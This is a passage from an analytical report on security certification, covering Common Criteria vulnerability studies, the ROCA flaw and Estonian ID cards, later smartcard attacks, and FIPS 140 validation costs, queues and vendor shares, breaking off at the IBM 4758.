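2. It kept only the platform records with the same vendor and the same main version number. A certified version 5.1.2 could match a record for 5.1 but not one for 5.2.
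3. It scored how closely the names agreed, by counting the characters it would have to insert or delete to turn one into the other, and accepted records above a threshold.
4. It assigned to the certificate every CVE that the database linked to an accepted record.

Two of the researchers then independently checked 100 randomly chosen certificates for which the program had found a match. They found that 89 per cent of the matches were correct and that 81 per cent of the certificates contained no errors. The check did not measure how many matches the program had missed. The program found a platform record for only 684 certificates, or 13 per cent, and it could not link vulnerabilities to products without one. Janovsky and colleagues therefore treat their counts as a lower bound.

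The team left smartcards, the chip cards used for payment and identity, out of most of the analysis. Smartcard makers do not use the CVE catalogue as their main channel for reporting flaws, and the program found only two distinct vulnerabilities in these products, affecting 23 certificates. Most certificates at EAL4 and above are for smartcards, so counting smartcards as almost flawless would have made the higher assurance levels look better than the evidence warrants.

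### What the matches showed

The team found at least one known vulnerability for 362 certificates, 88 of them active and 274 archived. The share of certificates this represents depends on which ones are counted. The table assumes that none of the 362 are for smartcards and that smartcards make up 32 per cent of all certificates, their share in the team's later work.

| Certificates counted | Number | Share with a known vulnerability |
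|---|---|---|
| All | 5,356 | 7% |
| All except smartcards | About 3,640 | 10% |
| Those with a platform record | 684 | 53% |

The 7 per cent figure is too low because most products had no database record in which a flaw could appear. The 53 per cent figure is probably too high because a product often enters the database only when somebody reports a flaw in it. The true rate could lie almost anywhere in between.

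Of the vulnerabilities, 59 per cent were disclosed after the product's certification date and the rest before it. Evaluators did not necessarily miss the flaws disclosed later, which may sit in parts of the product they never examined. Vendors may have patched the flaws disclosed earlier without changing the version number, so the certified product may not have had them. Public documents rarely show whether either of these happened. Forty per cent of the vulnerabilities were disclosed while the certificate was valid, when buyers had most reason to rely on it.

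Evaluation had not obviously eliminated any common type of mistake. The most common of the 3,114 vulnerabilities were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for it (892), failures to check input (487) and leaks of sensitive information (349). The eight most common weaknesses in a separate collection from open-source projects were all among the 15 most common in certified products.

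Janovsky and colleagues also tested whether products at higher assurance levels had fewer or less severe flaws. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and +1 when they agree. They measured severity by the standard CVE score, from 0 to 10, and counted only flaws disclosed while the certificate was valid. The table gives the results for the overall level and for some of the requirements that make it up.

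| Requirement | Correlation with number of CVEs | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation Assurance Level | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability assessment | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Independent testing | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Control over product versions and parts | −0.07 | −0.35 |
| Procedures for fixing reported flaws | +0.06 | +0.14 |

A product's assurance level had no statistically significant link with its number of CVEs. Products at higher levels did have less severe flaws, and chance is a very unlikely explanation, but the correlation of −0.28 is only moderate. Its square is about 0.08, so the level accounts for roughly 8 per cent of the variation in the severity rankings. Severity can be averaged only for products with a known flaw, and the reported significance implies that the correlation is based on about 200 such products. The positive correlations in the last row may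 mean that vendors who invite reports of flaws receive more of them.

Because every product in the study held a certificate, these correlations cannot show whether certification works. Suppose uncertified firewalls average six published flaws each, and certified ones average three at both EAL2 and EAL4. Evaluation has halved the number of flaws, yet the correlation between level and number of flaws is zero. It would also be zero if uncertified firewalls averaged three flaws and evaluation achieved nothing. The link with severity may exist because vendors that pay for EAL4 have better engineers to begin with, or simpler products.

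A buyer can still conclude that, of two certified products, the one certified at the higher level probably has about as many known flaws as the other, but that its flaws are probably somewhat less serious. To learn whether certification itself helps, researchers would have to compare certified products with uncertified ones of the same type, age and popularity, since more people look for flaws in widely used products. They could also track one vendor's products before and after its first evaluation.

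### Fixing a certified product

Few vendors used the maintenance programme, which lets them change a certified product without a full new evaluation. *A Quantitative Analysis of Common Criteria Certification Practice* (Kaluvuri, Bezzi and Roudier, 2014) found that the programme covered 22 per cent of certified products, or about 15 per cent excluding chips and smartcards.

Kaluvuri and colleagues also searched the vulnerability database by hand for database products and operating systems certified at slightly above EAL4. They found known vulnerabilities in 25 per cent of the database products under maintenance and in 85 per cent of those outside it. The samples must be small, since one of the study's charts lists only 13 database products at about that level. Products outside maintenance may also have been older, which would have given people more time to find their flaws. The researchers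 did not claim that the flaws affected the certified configuration.

Maintenance updates did not always fix the flaws that prompted them. Janovsky and colleagues read 25 updates that vendors had issued after a flaw in a certified product was disclosed. One changed only the user guidance, to keep users from turning on a vulnerable feature that was off by default. Another, issued three years after certification, fixed three vulnerabilities that had been public before the product was certified. In several updates, the flaw was declared to be outside the evaluated part of the product, for reasons given in an impact analysis that the scheme does not publish.

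Schemes also seem to have withdrawn few certificates over published flaws. The team found 43 certificates that had lasted less than a year, which suggests they were ended early, but only two of those products had a known CVE.

### ROCA and the Estonian identity cards

The best-documented failure involved smartcards, which are missing from these statistics. In 2017 Nemec, Sys and colleagues showed in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* how to work out private keys that chips from the German manufacturer Infineon had generated. The flaw, known as ROCA, was in an Infineon software library used in devices certified at EAL5+, a level that few products outside the smartcard industry reach, and under FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard for encryption modules.

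The chips used RSA, a method in which the owner keeps two large prime numbers, p and q, secret and publishes their product N. Anyone who can recover p and q from N can sign documents as the owner. Finding large primes is slow work for a small chip. Infineon's library, probably to save time, built every prime to a fixed pattern:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

M is a known number, the product of the first several dozen primes, so primes for keys of the same size differ only in k and a. For a 512-bit key, p is 256 bits long, but k has only 37 bits and a has 62, so the library was choosing among 2^99 candidates instead of about 2^256.

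An attacker who guesses a correctly knows the remainder when p is divided by M. Don Coppersmith's method can then recover the rest of p if the attacker knows about half of its bits. There are too many values of a to try them all, but M is much larger than the method requires. Nemec and colleagues therefore replaced M with a smaller number that divides it, to make the number of guesses feasible. They estimated that breaking a 2,048-bit key, the usual size at the time, would cost at most $40,305 on rented Amazon computers and half that on average. A 1,024-bit key would cost at most $76.

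The pattern also made vulnerable keys easy to spot. Modulo M, p and q are both powers of 65537, so N is too, and a laptop can check this in microseconds. The team tested the keys of 130,152 randomly chosen Estonian citizens and found 71,417 (55 per cent) vulnerable. All 4,414 keys from Estonia's e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were vulnerable.

The library had been in use since at least 2012, so the flaw survived at least five years of certified use. The researchers found it by studying keys that the chips had produced, without seeing any of Infineon's code. Nemec and colleagues argue that secrecy delayed the discovery and that certification encouraged the secrecy. Evaluators give extra credit for a design that attackers would struggle to obtain, and Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification.

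The researchers told Infineon about the vulnerability in February 2017. IT Pro's *Ex-Estonian president* reports that Toomas Hendrik Ilves said neither Infineon nor Gemalto, which made the cards, told Estonia. The Estonian authorities learned of it from the researchers on 30 August, according to *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017), by the state's Information System Authority (RIA). Municipal elections in which people could vote online with the cards were weeks away.

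Estonia had received an indirect warning. On 20 June an Austrian e-health provider's incident report went to all EU member states. It named two vulnerable card products and mentioned a weakness in a library that generated RSA keys. Janovsky and colleagues later tried to trace the Estonian card from that report using only certification documents. The two products' certificates referred to two certified Infineon chips, and more than 100 other certificates referred to those chips. The Estonian card's certificate was not among them, because the card used a different Infineon chip with the same library. To find it, an official would have had to realise that the products shared the library, look up its version number and search for every chip that contained it.

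The public vulnerability entry was little help either. It gave the library's version but described the affected products as security chips in laptops, leaving out most of the smartcards. A search of the Common Criteria portal for the version number returned 32 certificates. The team's software linked 16 certificates to the flaw directly and found another 119 that referred to them. Much of the information Estonia needed was in Common Criteria documents, but it was scattered across thousands of PDF files, with no index of which certified products shared which parts.

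Estonia recovered partly through good design. According to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017), it suspended the digital credentials on the affected cards in early November. It moved to elliptic-curve cryptography, which does not rely on RSA keys, and holders could update their cards over the internet. RIA's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) reports 800,000 affected cards, out of at least a billion affected chips worldwide. RIA says the damage would have been much worse if the cards had not contained several cryptographic libraries. It also found that vendors and the international warning systems had failed to alert Estonia, and thought those systems were better suited to incidents that had already done harm.

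### Shared chips and later flaws

The library reached so many products because certified smartcards are built in layers. A card maker that uses a certified chip only has to show that it uses the chip correctly, and does not have to pay for the chip to be evaluated again. This helps small card makers, but it also ties them to a few chip suppliers. Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024) mapped these links in *Chain of trust* and found that about a dozen components underpin more than 10 per cent of all certified products. The most relied-upon component was an Infineon chip with the ROCA flaw, which 77 other certified products relied on directly or through another product.

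Products with more dependants also tended to have higher assurance levels, so flaws in the most trusted components could do the most damage. In a sample of 15 clusters of related products, a serious flaw in the most widely used component would probably have spread to about 70 per cent of the products that relied on it. According to the latest figures in *sec-certs* (Matyas and Svenda, 2026), ten products are used in 16 per cent of all active smartcards.

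Some schemes try to limit the risk by requiring a new evaluation of the oldest component in a product every 18 months. Janovsky and colleagues found that the Dutch scheme missed this deadline in 1 per cent of the cases they examined, and the German scheme in 23 per cent. Compliance with the same rule therefore depended heavily on which country issued the certificate.

Elliptic-curve cryptography, Estonia's remedy, also had problems on certified chips. Each elliptic-curve signature uses a fresh secret number, and if a chip takes slightly longer to process some numbers than others, its timing reveals information about them. An attacker who times enough signatures can work out the private key. Two groups of researchers exploited this in 2019. The TPM-Fail attack broke an STMicroelectronics security chip that held both Common Criteria and FIPS 140 certificates. The Minerva attack affected several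 products, including the Athena IDProtect smartcard, which also held both certificates. The TPM-Fail paper listed one vulnerable Common Criteria certificate, and Janovsky and colleagues found six that matched the vulnerable versions.

EUCLEAK, which Thomas Roche of the French security laboratory NinjaLab published in September 2024, also depended on uneven timing, in this case in Infineon's elliptic-curve software. Roche held a probe near the chip to record its electromagnetic emissions and recovered the private key of a YubiKey 5, a widely used login token. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. Infineon had a corrected library by the time Roche published, but as far as he knew, the new library had not yet passed its own evaluation.

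### Whether attacks are too costly to matter

Defenders of certified chips can reply that these attacks are rare and expensive. Margus Arm, the head of RIA's electronic identity department, made this argument in Postimees' *Criminals could have theoretically made digital clones*, saying that "the danger remains mathematical". RIA had no evidence that anyone had misused an Estonian identity. EUCLEAK requires physical possession of the device, special equipment and considerable skill. Smartcard evaluators test for physical attacks, which may be partly why the successful ones are so difficult.

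The defence is weaker for ROCA, because the attacker needs only the victim's public key, and Estonia published its citizens' keys in a searchable directory. Each key also costs less to break when an attacker breaks many. Nemec and colleagues estimated that an attacker who already owned the computers, and broke enough keys to spread their cost, would pay at most $944 in electricity per 2,048-bit key. The average would be half that, so 1,000 keys would cost about $470,000, compared with $20 million on rented machines. Few thieves would pay that much to impersonate strangers, but a hostile state might. Ars Technica reported a warning that compromising 10 per cent of the cards used in a national vote might be enough to tip an election.

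Known cases are also an unreliable guide to how rare such flaws are. The smartcard industry seldom uses the public catalogue, secrecy slows outside researchers, and both ROCA and EUCLEAK went undetected for years in widely used chips. A flaw is expensive even if nobody exploits it. Estonia had to repair hundreds of thousands of cards, and the Spanish police deactivated the digital certificates on identity cards issued since April 2015. More than 17 million Spanish cards could have been affected, according to a Spanish news site cited by IT Pro.

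### What the certificate covered

Another defence is that people blame certificates for flaws in things the evaluators never examined. This is a fair criticism of the vulnerability counts. Janovsky and colleagues treated every part of a product as evaluated, because a program cannot reliably tell from the documents which parts were, and they concede that this is technically an error. Some of the 3,114 vulnerabilities must lie outside the certified part.

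But a certificate is less useful to a buyer when it covers less of the product. The computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro made this point about a version of Windows certified at EAL4. As Janovsky and colleagues summarise his argument, the level means little without knowing what the evaluation assumed, which in this case was a well-managed group of users with no hostile intent. Under that assumption, evaluators can carefully check that colleagues cannot open one another's files and still learn little about how the system would cope with a determined attacker on the internet.

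Two other vendors that GAO visited had used a similarly limited template, the Controlled Access Protection Profile, which covers only "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security. In a more extreme case, the evaluation of a certified network camera assumed that no attacker could connect a device to the camera's local network, so its network connection, an obvious target, probably went untested.

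Vendors can also respond to a vulnerability by narrowing what the certificate covers instead of fixing the product. Janovsky and colleagues found cases of this, though they accept that it can be reasonable when nobody can update the component, as with many chips already in use. Buyers who look only at the list of certified products would not notice the change.

The defence fits Minerva fairly well. The certified Atmel library behind the Athena card offered a secure and a fast version of its elliptic-curve operations, and its security target disclosed that the fast version had no protection against this type of leak. The card's developers probably used the fast version by mistake, so the failure lay in the evaluation of the card, which should have caught the error. The defence does not fit ROCA, because the German certificate for one of the vulnerable Infineon chips lists the RSA library by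 name and version number in its title, and generating keys was one of the library's main functions.

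## FIPS 140: the price of validation and the queue for it

Common Criteria certificates mattered mainly to agencies that handled national security information, and even those agencies could put off compliance. The US rule on encryption is stricter. When a federal agency has to protect data with encryption, it must use a cryptographic module (the hardware or software in a product that performs encryption and holds keys) that has passed FIPS 140. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* counts data encrypted any other way as "unprotected plaintext". A start-up's uncertified encryption therefore does not satisfy the rule, however good it is.

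NIST, the US government's standards institute, runs the programme (the CMVP) with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. By April 2026 the CMVP had validated (its term for certified) more than 5,000 modules, and over 1,000 of those validations were still active.

### From laboratory to certificate

The official sequence, on NIST's *Modules In Process* page, runs as follows:

1. The vendor signs a contract with an accredited laboratory and hands over the module and its documents. The laboratory tests the module against the standard.
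2. The laboratory sends its report to the CMVP with a signed recommendation, and NIST collects a fee.
3. CMVP staff make a quick "triage" check and send any comments back to the laboratory.
4. The report waits until a reviewer is free. The public list marks it "Pending Review".
5. Reviewers read the report and send the laboratory a single set of comments. The laboratory answers them, with more testing if necessary, and the two sides can go back and forth several times.
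6. After a final check, the CMVP assigns a certificate number and publishes the result.

The standard has four security levels. Hardware at Level 2 and above needs physical tests, such as tests of its tamper seals, while much ordinary software aims for Level 1. In *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, Lawlor (2025) estimated that a typical Level 1 validation took about a year, of which testing took only two to four months. Lawlor, who works for Lightship Security, one of 23 accredited laboratories, told vendors that a module has to meet every requirement to pass.

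Before the CMVP will accept a module, a separate team has to validate its entropy source, which supplies the randomness for making keys. Geomys, a small firm that maintains the encryption code of the Go programming language, went through this in 2025. Its *Go and FIPS 140 November update* (2025) lists 27 combinations of operating system and machine that it was submitting. The laboratory had also asked for another 300 million samples to satisfy a new check. Two months earlier, Geomys had learned that the smaller queue for entropy validation, "once quick", now took up to three months.

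### What validation costs

The schedule NIST (2026) published in January charges $16,000 for a new Level 1 module, rising to $19,000 for Level 4. A new entropy source costs $5,500. NIST adds $3,000 or $4,000 if a report takes reviewers extra time because the module is complex or the paperwork is poor, and first-time applicants seem most likely to incur this surcharge. In fiscal year 2018 NIST charged $6,000 for a Level 1 module, and entropy sources had no separate fee as late as 2022. A new Level 1 module with its own new entropy source now costs $21,500 in NIST fees, before any surcharge.

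Even so, the fee is a small part of the total cost. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, about makers of specialised encryption hardware, puts FIPS 140-3 certification at $200,000 or more once laboratory and consultancy costs are included. The example in the first section uses a $200,000 certificate, so the burdens calculated there for a small and a large firm apply here.

Changing a certified module is cheaper than certifying a new one. NIST charges $2,500 for several kinds of limited change, including fixes for published vulnerabilities, and $5,500 for larger updates, and the laboratory charges its own fees on top. The penalty for improving a product is therefore nominally smaller than under the Common Criteria, but a vendor that changes its code before the CMVP finishes reviewing the old version still has to keep both versions.

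### How the backlog built up

In September 2020, as FIPS 140-3 was about to replace FIPS 140-2, NIST warned of "a significant backlog" on its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2020) page and encouraged agencies to use modules that already had certificates. This was sensible advice for buyers, but it steered them away from vendors still waiting for validation and toward competitors that already had certificates.

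The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 made entry harder for newcomers. The CMVP stopped accepting new FIPS 140-2 submissions in September 2021, with an extension to the end of March 2022 for vendors that had prior approval. After that, newcomers could apply only under FIPS 140-3. By early 2024 the CMVP had validated just 19 modules under the new standard, according to *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that helps vendors through the process. Meanwhile, vendors with FIPS 140-2 certificates could keep selling to new federal customers, some of them until September 2026. For about two years, the change unintentionally came close to closing this market to newcomers.

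The CMVP responded by issuing certificates sooner and for a shorter time. In February 2024 it announced interim validation for modules submitted before that January, and in June it began issuing these certificates, which lasted two years instead of five. The laboratory atsec wrote that they carried "reduced assurance" because the CMVP had reviewed the modules less rigorously. By the time of atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025), the CMVP had issued over 147 of them.

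For a vendor shut out of the market, an interim certificate was far better than waiting in the queue, but it cost more per year of use. A $200,000 validation costs $40,000 a year over five years, but $100,000 a year over two if the vendor then has to start again.

The CMVP closed the interim option on 1 December 2024 because, according to atsec, the queue had improved so much. Ten months later Lawlor judged that the measures had not significantly shortened waiting times. On 24 September 2025 the CMVP's list had 236 modules, and laboratories had another 243 from about 100 vendors. The programme had around 15 people and had issued seven certificates in August and September. On 1 October the CMVP nevertheless told the laboratories to expect a six-month queue by the end of 2025 and no queue by mid-2026.

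Its staffing gave little reason to believe this. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported in January that the NIST laboratory that includes the programme had lost about 89 people during 2025 and had 289 left. In the article, David Hawes, who manages the programme, said the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, "in spite of the loss". The last 30 validations had taken an average of 348 days, during which the newcomer in the earlier examples would spend about $1.7 million on salaries.

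### Estimating the wait

The usual way to estimate a wait is to divide the number of modules in the queue by the number of certificates issued each month:

wait in months = modules waiting ÷ certificates issued per month

For September 2025, this gives 236 ÷ 3.5, or 67 months. Nobody on the list at that time seems likely to have waited nearly that long. Geomys's first Go module joined the list in May 2025 and received its certificate on 27 April 2026, after 342 days.

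The formula failed because the CMVP sped up. Certificates are numbered in order, with occasional gaps, so the numbers give a rough monthly rate. The last one in November 2025 was 5098, according to NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025). The January edition (2026) reached 5151 on the 28th, and Geomys's certificate in April was number 5247. The CMVP therefore issued about 27 certificates a month over the winter and 33 a month in early spring, up from three or four a month the previous summer.

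The wait can change greatly when the office changes its pace. Suppose 240 modules are waiting and the office issues four certificates a month. The formula predicts a wait of 60 months for the last vendor in line. If after three months the office starts issuing 30 a month, it clears the remaining 228 modules in another 7.6 months, so the last vendor waits 10.6 months in total. Waits also lengthen when an office slows down. A list of 181 modules takes five and a half months to clear at 33 certificates a month and a year at 15.

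The formula also depends on what "waiting" means. On 30 November 2026, NIST's (2026) list had 181 modules, nine of them unnamed. The table shows where the other 172 were.

| Stage | Who has to act | Modules |
|---|---|---|
| Review | CMVP | 69 |
| Answering comments | Laboratory | 52 |
| Checking the answers | CMVP | 19 |
| Pending Review | CMVP | 13 |
| Correcting the report after triage | Laboratory | 13 |
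| Paying the fee | Laboratory and NIST | 3 |
| Final check | Both | 3 |

Only 13 modules were waiting for somebody to pick them up. At 33 modules a month, they would take 12 days to clear. The same calculation for the whole list gives five and a half months, which is closer to what a vendor experiences, but more than a third of the modules on the list were waiting for their own laboratories.

### What shortened the queue

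The list grew before it shrank. On 28 June 2026, when the queue was supposed to have disappeared, the list held 295 modules, according to *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), a copy saved by sec-certs, the Masaryk University project that also tracks Common Criteria certificates. More than 60 modules were still waiting for a reviewer, including one in Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. By 10 August sec-certs counted 217 modules on the list. The number waiting for a reviewer then fell to the 13 on the November list.

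Nine of those 13 had entered that stage since 28 October. The recent dates make the CMVP look slightly faster than it is, because the date resets whenever a module changes stage. Futurex's GSP4000, a hardware device for storing keys, has been "Pending Review" since 28 October but was also pending in June. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, have been pending since 2025, the oldest for almost 16 months. NIST gives no reason on the list, but a delay confined to one maker looks more like a problem with those submissions than with the queue.

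Automation has contributed less to the fall than the programme's publicity might suggest. NIST and eleven partners have been building a system in which laboratories submit test evidence as structured data, and software works out which requirements apply to a module and flags errors before human review. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, by Celi, Calis and colleagues on the project's staff, concedes that review has struggled to keep pace with the volume of modules. Lawlor described the system in October 2025 as a prototype, the guide was still a draft open for comment until June 2026, and the plan was to integrate the system into the programme over 18 months from September 2025. atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026* (2026) lists a talk that April on an "adoption roadmap".

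Simpler tools were already in use. On its website, NIST credits the interim certificates and a standard report format that software can process. Reviewers, many of them junior staff, used to read hundreds of pages of unsearchable PDFs, so a new format would save them time even if they asked the same questions. The CMVP also introduced a review checklist, and triage now catches bad reports before they take up a reviewer's time.

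The larger change was probably the CMVP's decision to review some modules less closely. Laboratories learned in October 2025 that, to cut the queue, it would do only "focused reviews" of some submissions, such as Level 1 software. The rise in certificates came within weeks, while the staff was shrinking. The government shutdown that autumn may also have helped for a few weeks. Reviewers kept working but the staff who processed fees did not, so fewer new reports could move forward. Geomys found in November that the queue had "moved unusually fast", and by December there had at one point been only six modules ahead of its own.

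Under lighter review, the government checks less of the laboratory's work, and the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. Anderson identified this weakness in the European scheme. But reviewers still ask questions. On 30 November, 71 of the 172 named modules (41 per cent) were in the exchange of comments with reviewers. The CMVP has also become stricter in some ways. It no longer lets a vendor defend a design by citing an earlier certificate that allowed it, so firms that know the precedents lose an advantage. Since the end of 2025, nearly every new module has had to contain its own entropy source.

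Whether the certificates now provide less assurance depends on how many mistakes the full reviews used to catch, which the CMVP does not include in the figures it gives vendors. Test quality matters more when fewer people read the results. Geomys found that most of NIST's test cases for ML-DSA, a new signature method designed to resist quantum computers, did not exercise the rejection steps they were meant to check, so code with a mistake in those steps could have passed.

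### Are waits still two years?

Many firms that sell encryption products or advice still describe a much slower process. ABI Research puts the wait before review at close to two years. Keyfactor's *FIPS 140-3* gives 18 to 30 months from start to certificate. Encryption Consulting's *Why the FIPS 140-3 Transition Is Harder Than It Looks* estimates 12 to 18 months from submission and calls the queue "a structural feature" that urgency cannot shorten.

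The saved copies of the public list can be used to test this, because they record when each module changed stage. The table follows Geomys's first two Go modules and one module each from Intel, Google and Amazon.

| Module | Joined the list | Days until review began | Days until certificate or final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geomys, first Go module | 20 May 2025 | 200 | 342 |
| Amazon, security engine for its Nitro cards | 24 May 2025 | 329 | 377 |
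| Intel, network control module | 7 June 2025 | 250 | 341 |
| Google, Knuckle module | 31 January 2026 | 168 | 189 |
| Geomys, second Go module | 29 April 2026 | 80 | At least 198 |

For modules submitted in mid-2025, review began after seven to eleven months and the whole process took about a year. That is consistent with the 348-day average and the lower end of Encryption Consulting's range. By then, a two-year wait for review was already out of date. The two modules submitted in 2026 went faster. Google's module spent 41 of its 168 days waiting for the laboratory to correct the report after triage. Geomys's second module was still in comments in mid-November and was no longer on the public list by the end of the month.

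Keyfactor's figure is harder to refute because it includes preparation and laboratory work. A vendor that spends six months on documents, four on testing and seven on the CMVP's list takes 17 months in all. A long estimate was reasonable in 2023, but today it mostly helps firms that sell a way round the queue. However, five modules are a small sample, and their makers know the process well. SafeLogic, which sells ready-validated modules, submitted one on 19 May 2026 and hoped for a certificate by the end of the year (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*). After 195 days it was still in the exchange of comments. Some modules wait much longer, including one of Cisco's routers, which has been waiting for its laboratory's answers since January.

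The two modules from small firms in the table did not take noticeably longer than those from Intel and Amazon, so the CMVP seems to treat large and small vendors alike once they are on the list. But Amazon, unlike the small vendors, had other products to sell during its 377-day wait.

### The changeover of September 2026

Under NIST's timetable, every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate became "historical" after 21 September 2026. Agencies may keep a historical module in existing systems but should not put it into new ones. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services, reported 614 FIPS 140-3 certifications in July, with 285 modules in review and 234 in laboratories. More than 1,000 certificates were active across both standards in April, so the deadline probably affected several hundred.

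On the November list, 37 modules from 23 vendors had been in the same stage since before 21 September, so they were already being validated when the old certificates lapsed and still had no new one ten weeks later. They include modules from Citrix, Commvault, Riverbed and Nokia, as well as Google, IBM and Intel. The true number that missed the deadline is higher, because this count leaves out many modules that changed stage after it. But not all of these vendors were left without a certificate to sell under. Google had four versions of its BoringCrypto library on the list at once, and a vendor may have an older FIPS 140-3 certificate for the same product, or be validating a product that never had a predecessor.

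Keyfactor describes vendors without a FIPS 140-3 certificate as effectively locked out of new federal purchases. That matches the rule as written, but NIST and FedRAMP softened it. NIST told agencies to keep using FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements became available. FedRAMP let cloud providers switch to a certified FIPS 140-3 module, stay on the old one, or move early to a new one still undergoing validation. Providers who chose either of the last two had to record the module as an open vulnerability.

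These concessions helped firms with products already installed. A vendor with a historical certificate could not easily win new federal systems, but it kept its existing ones and the income from them, while a newcomer whose first certificate was late had neither. The old modules had not changed, and their continued use suggests that the government does not really regard encryption without a current certificate as plaintext, at least in products it has already bought.

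### Who is in the queue

The November list also shows roughly who takes part. The table merges different spellings of the same name and counts Juniper with its owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). Other subsidiaries that file under their own names, such as IBM's Red Hat, are counted separately.

| Vendor | Modules | Share of the 172 named |
|---|---|---|
| HPE, including Juniper | 13 | 7.6% |
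| Google | 8 | 4.7% |
| Motorola Solutions | 8 | 4.7% |
| Samsung | 8 | 4.7% |
| Canonical | 7 | 4.1% |
| Thales | 7 | 4.1% |
| Amazon | 6 | 3.5% |
| Oracle | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qualcomm | 6 | 3.5% |
| Broadcom or Fortinet (each) | 5 | 2.9% |

The ten largest applicants account for 43 per cent of the modules, and 39 of the 70 vendors have only one. Treating each vendor's share of modules as its market share gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 275, far below the 1,800 that marks a highly concentrated market. Grouping subsidiaries with their parents more strictly would raise the index somewhat but leave it far below that threshold.

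This is evidence against the simplest version of the entrenchment argument, in which a few giants end up with all the certificates, but it is weaker than it looks. The shares measure applications, not sales, and one HPE module may earn more than the next thirty combined. Firms that never applied are missing from the data. Many of the 39 companies with a single module are also large or long-established, such as Hitachi, Dell and Toshiba.

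Large firms also help to design the new process. The vendors among NIST's partners in the automation project are Apple, Amazon, Cisco, Microsoft, the chipmaker NXP and the Linux company SUSE. All of them responded to a public invitation. Faster review would help a firm with one product at least as much as a firm with forty, but the submission software may suit companies that can spare engineers to connect it to their own systems.

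### Buying a module that is already validated

A vendor can avoid most of the expense by using somebody else's module. Lawlor advises vendors to "take the well worn path" and consider rebranding a module that has already passed, such as the one from OpenSSL, a widely used free encryption library. In a rebrand, the CMVP issues a certificate in the buyer's name for the supplier's validated module. NIST charges $2,500 for this, compared with $16,000 or more for a new module. The buyer must also pay the supplier, but it avoids most of the testing and the long exchange with reviewers.

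Several companies make a business of this. Geomys' paid support includes certificates rebranded in the customer's name. When the Go module passed, Geomys' *Go and FIPS 140 May update* (2026) urged firms that wanted a rebrand to get in touch as soon as possible. SafeLogic sells its CryptoComply modules the same way. wolfSSL and the Legion of the Bouncy Castle, a charity-backed group whose code many Java programs use, also have modules on the November list.

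The trade in validated modules is probably the most effective protection small vendors have under FIPS 140. A two-person company could not sensibly spend $200,000 and a year validating its own module, but it can build on one that Geomys or OpenSSL has already had validated. It then pays a price that suppliers compete over instead of a fixed cost. Buying a module also solves the engineering problem, since few firms have anyone who can write good encryption code.

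Large vendors also build on modules made by others. A June document accompanying a Cisco module describes the module as "based on the Geomys Go Cryptographic Module" (Cisco, 2026). Cisco therefore depends on a far smaller company for part of its encryption, whereas critics of certification usually fear the reverse. In January, NIST validated modules from Broadcom and Musarubra that were based on OpenSSL's.

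The same shortcut brings back the problem of the shared Infineon chips. On the November list, eight modules from six vendors (Canonical, HPE, Oracle, SAP, Thales and Wind River) have "OpenSSL" in their names. Seven vendors, including Amazon, Red Hat and Hitachi, have a module built on the Linux kernel's encryption code. Each module has its own certificate or application, so the list looks more varied than the underlying code is. A mistake in OpenSSL could affect the products of all six vendors and of the companies that buy from them, and each would then have to get a corrected version through the CMVP.

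## Flaws found in validated cryptographic modules

The cost of validation, and the narrower choice it leaves federal agencies, are easier to justify if validated modules are safer than others.

### Errors that laboratories caught

The best evidence on FIPS 140 comes from the laboratories' records. In 2002 Annabelle Lee, the CMVP's director, said that 80 of 164 modules submitted for evaluation had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management, according to Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002). In a separate programme that tests whether vendors have implemented encryption algorithms correctly, 88 of 332 implementations had security flaws. Almost all the products had errors in their documentation.

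NIST's 2011 handout *ITL's Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* gives later figures for modules, and its 2011 handout *ITL's Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program (CAVP)* gives them for algorithms.

| Share with security flaws | 2002 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | 49% | 61% |
| Algorithm implementations | 27% | 8% |

The fall for algorithms is plausible because NIST publishes sample inputs with the correct answers, so developers can check their code before they submit it. Modules have no equivalent. The number of vendors also grew from 60 in 2002 to more than 350 by 2011, so many later applicants were probably making beginners' mistakes.

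NIST concluded that without the programme the government would have had "less than a 50 percent chance" of buying correctly implemented encryption. That claim is somewhat stronger than the figures support, because it assumes that the modules vendors submitted were typical of what agencies would otherwise have bought, and that a module is correct once it passes. Vendors also have less reason to look for mistakes themselves if they expect a laboratory to find them. NIST did not say how serious the flaws were, so a weak tamper seal may count the same as a predictable key. Still, in 2011 vendors were correcting security flaws in about three of every five modules during testing, twice the share that the head of the US Common Criteria scheme reported in 2004.

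### The IBM 4758

These figures cover only the part of a product that the laboratory examines. The IBM 4758 was an add-on card that stored a bank's encryption keys and limited what the bank's staff could do with them. It was the first system to receive level 4, the highest FIPS 140 rating. Anyone who tried to open it had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard epoxy, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

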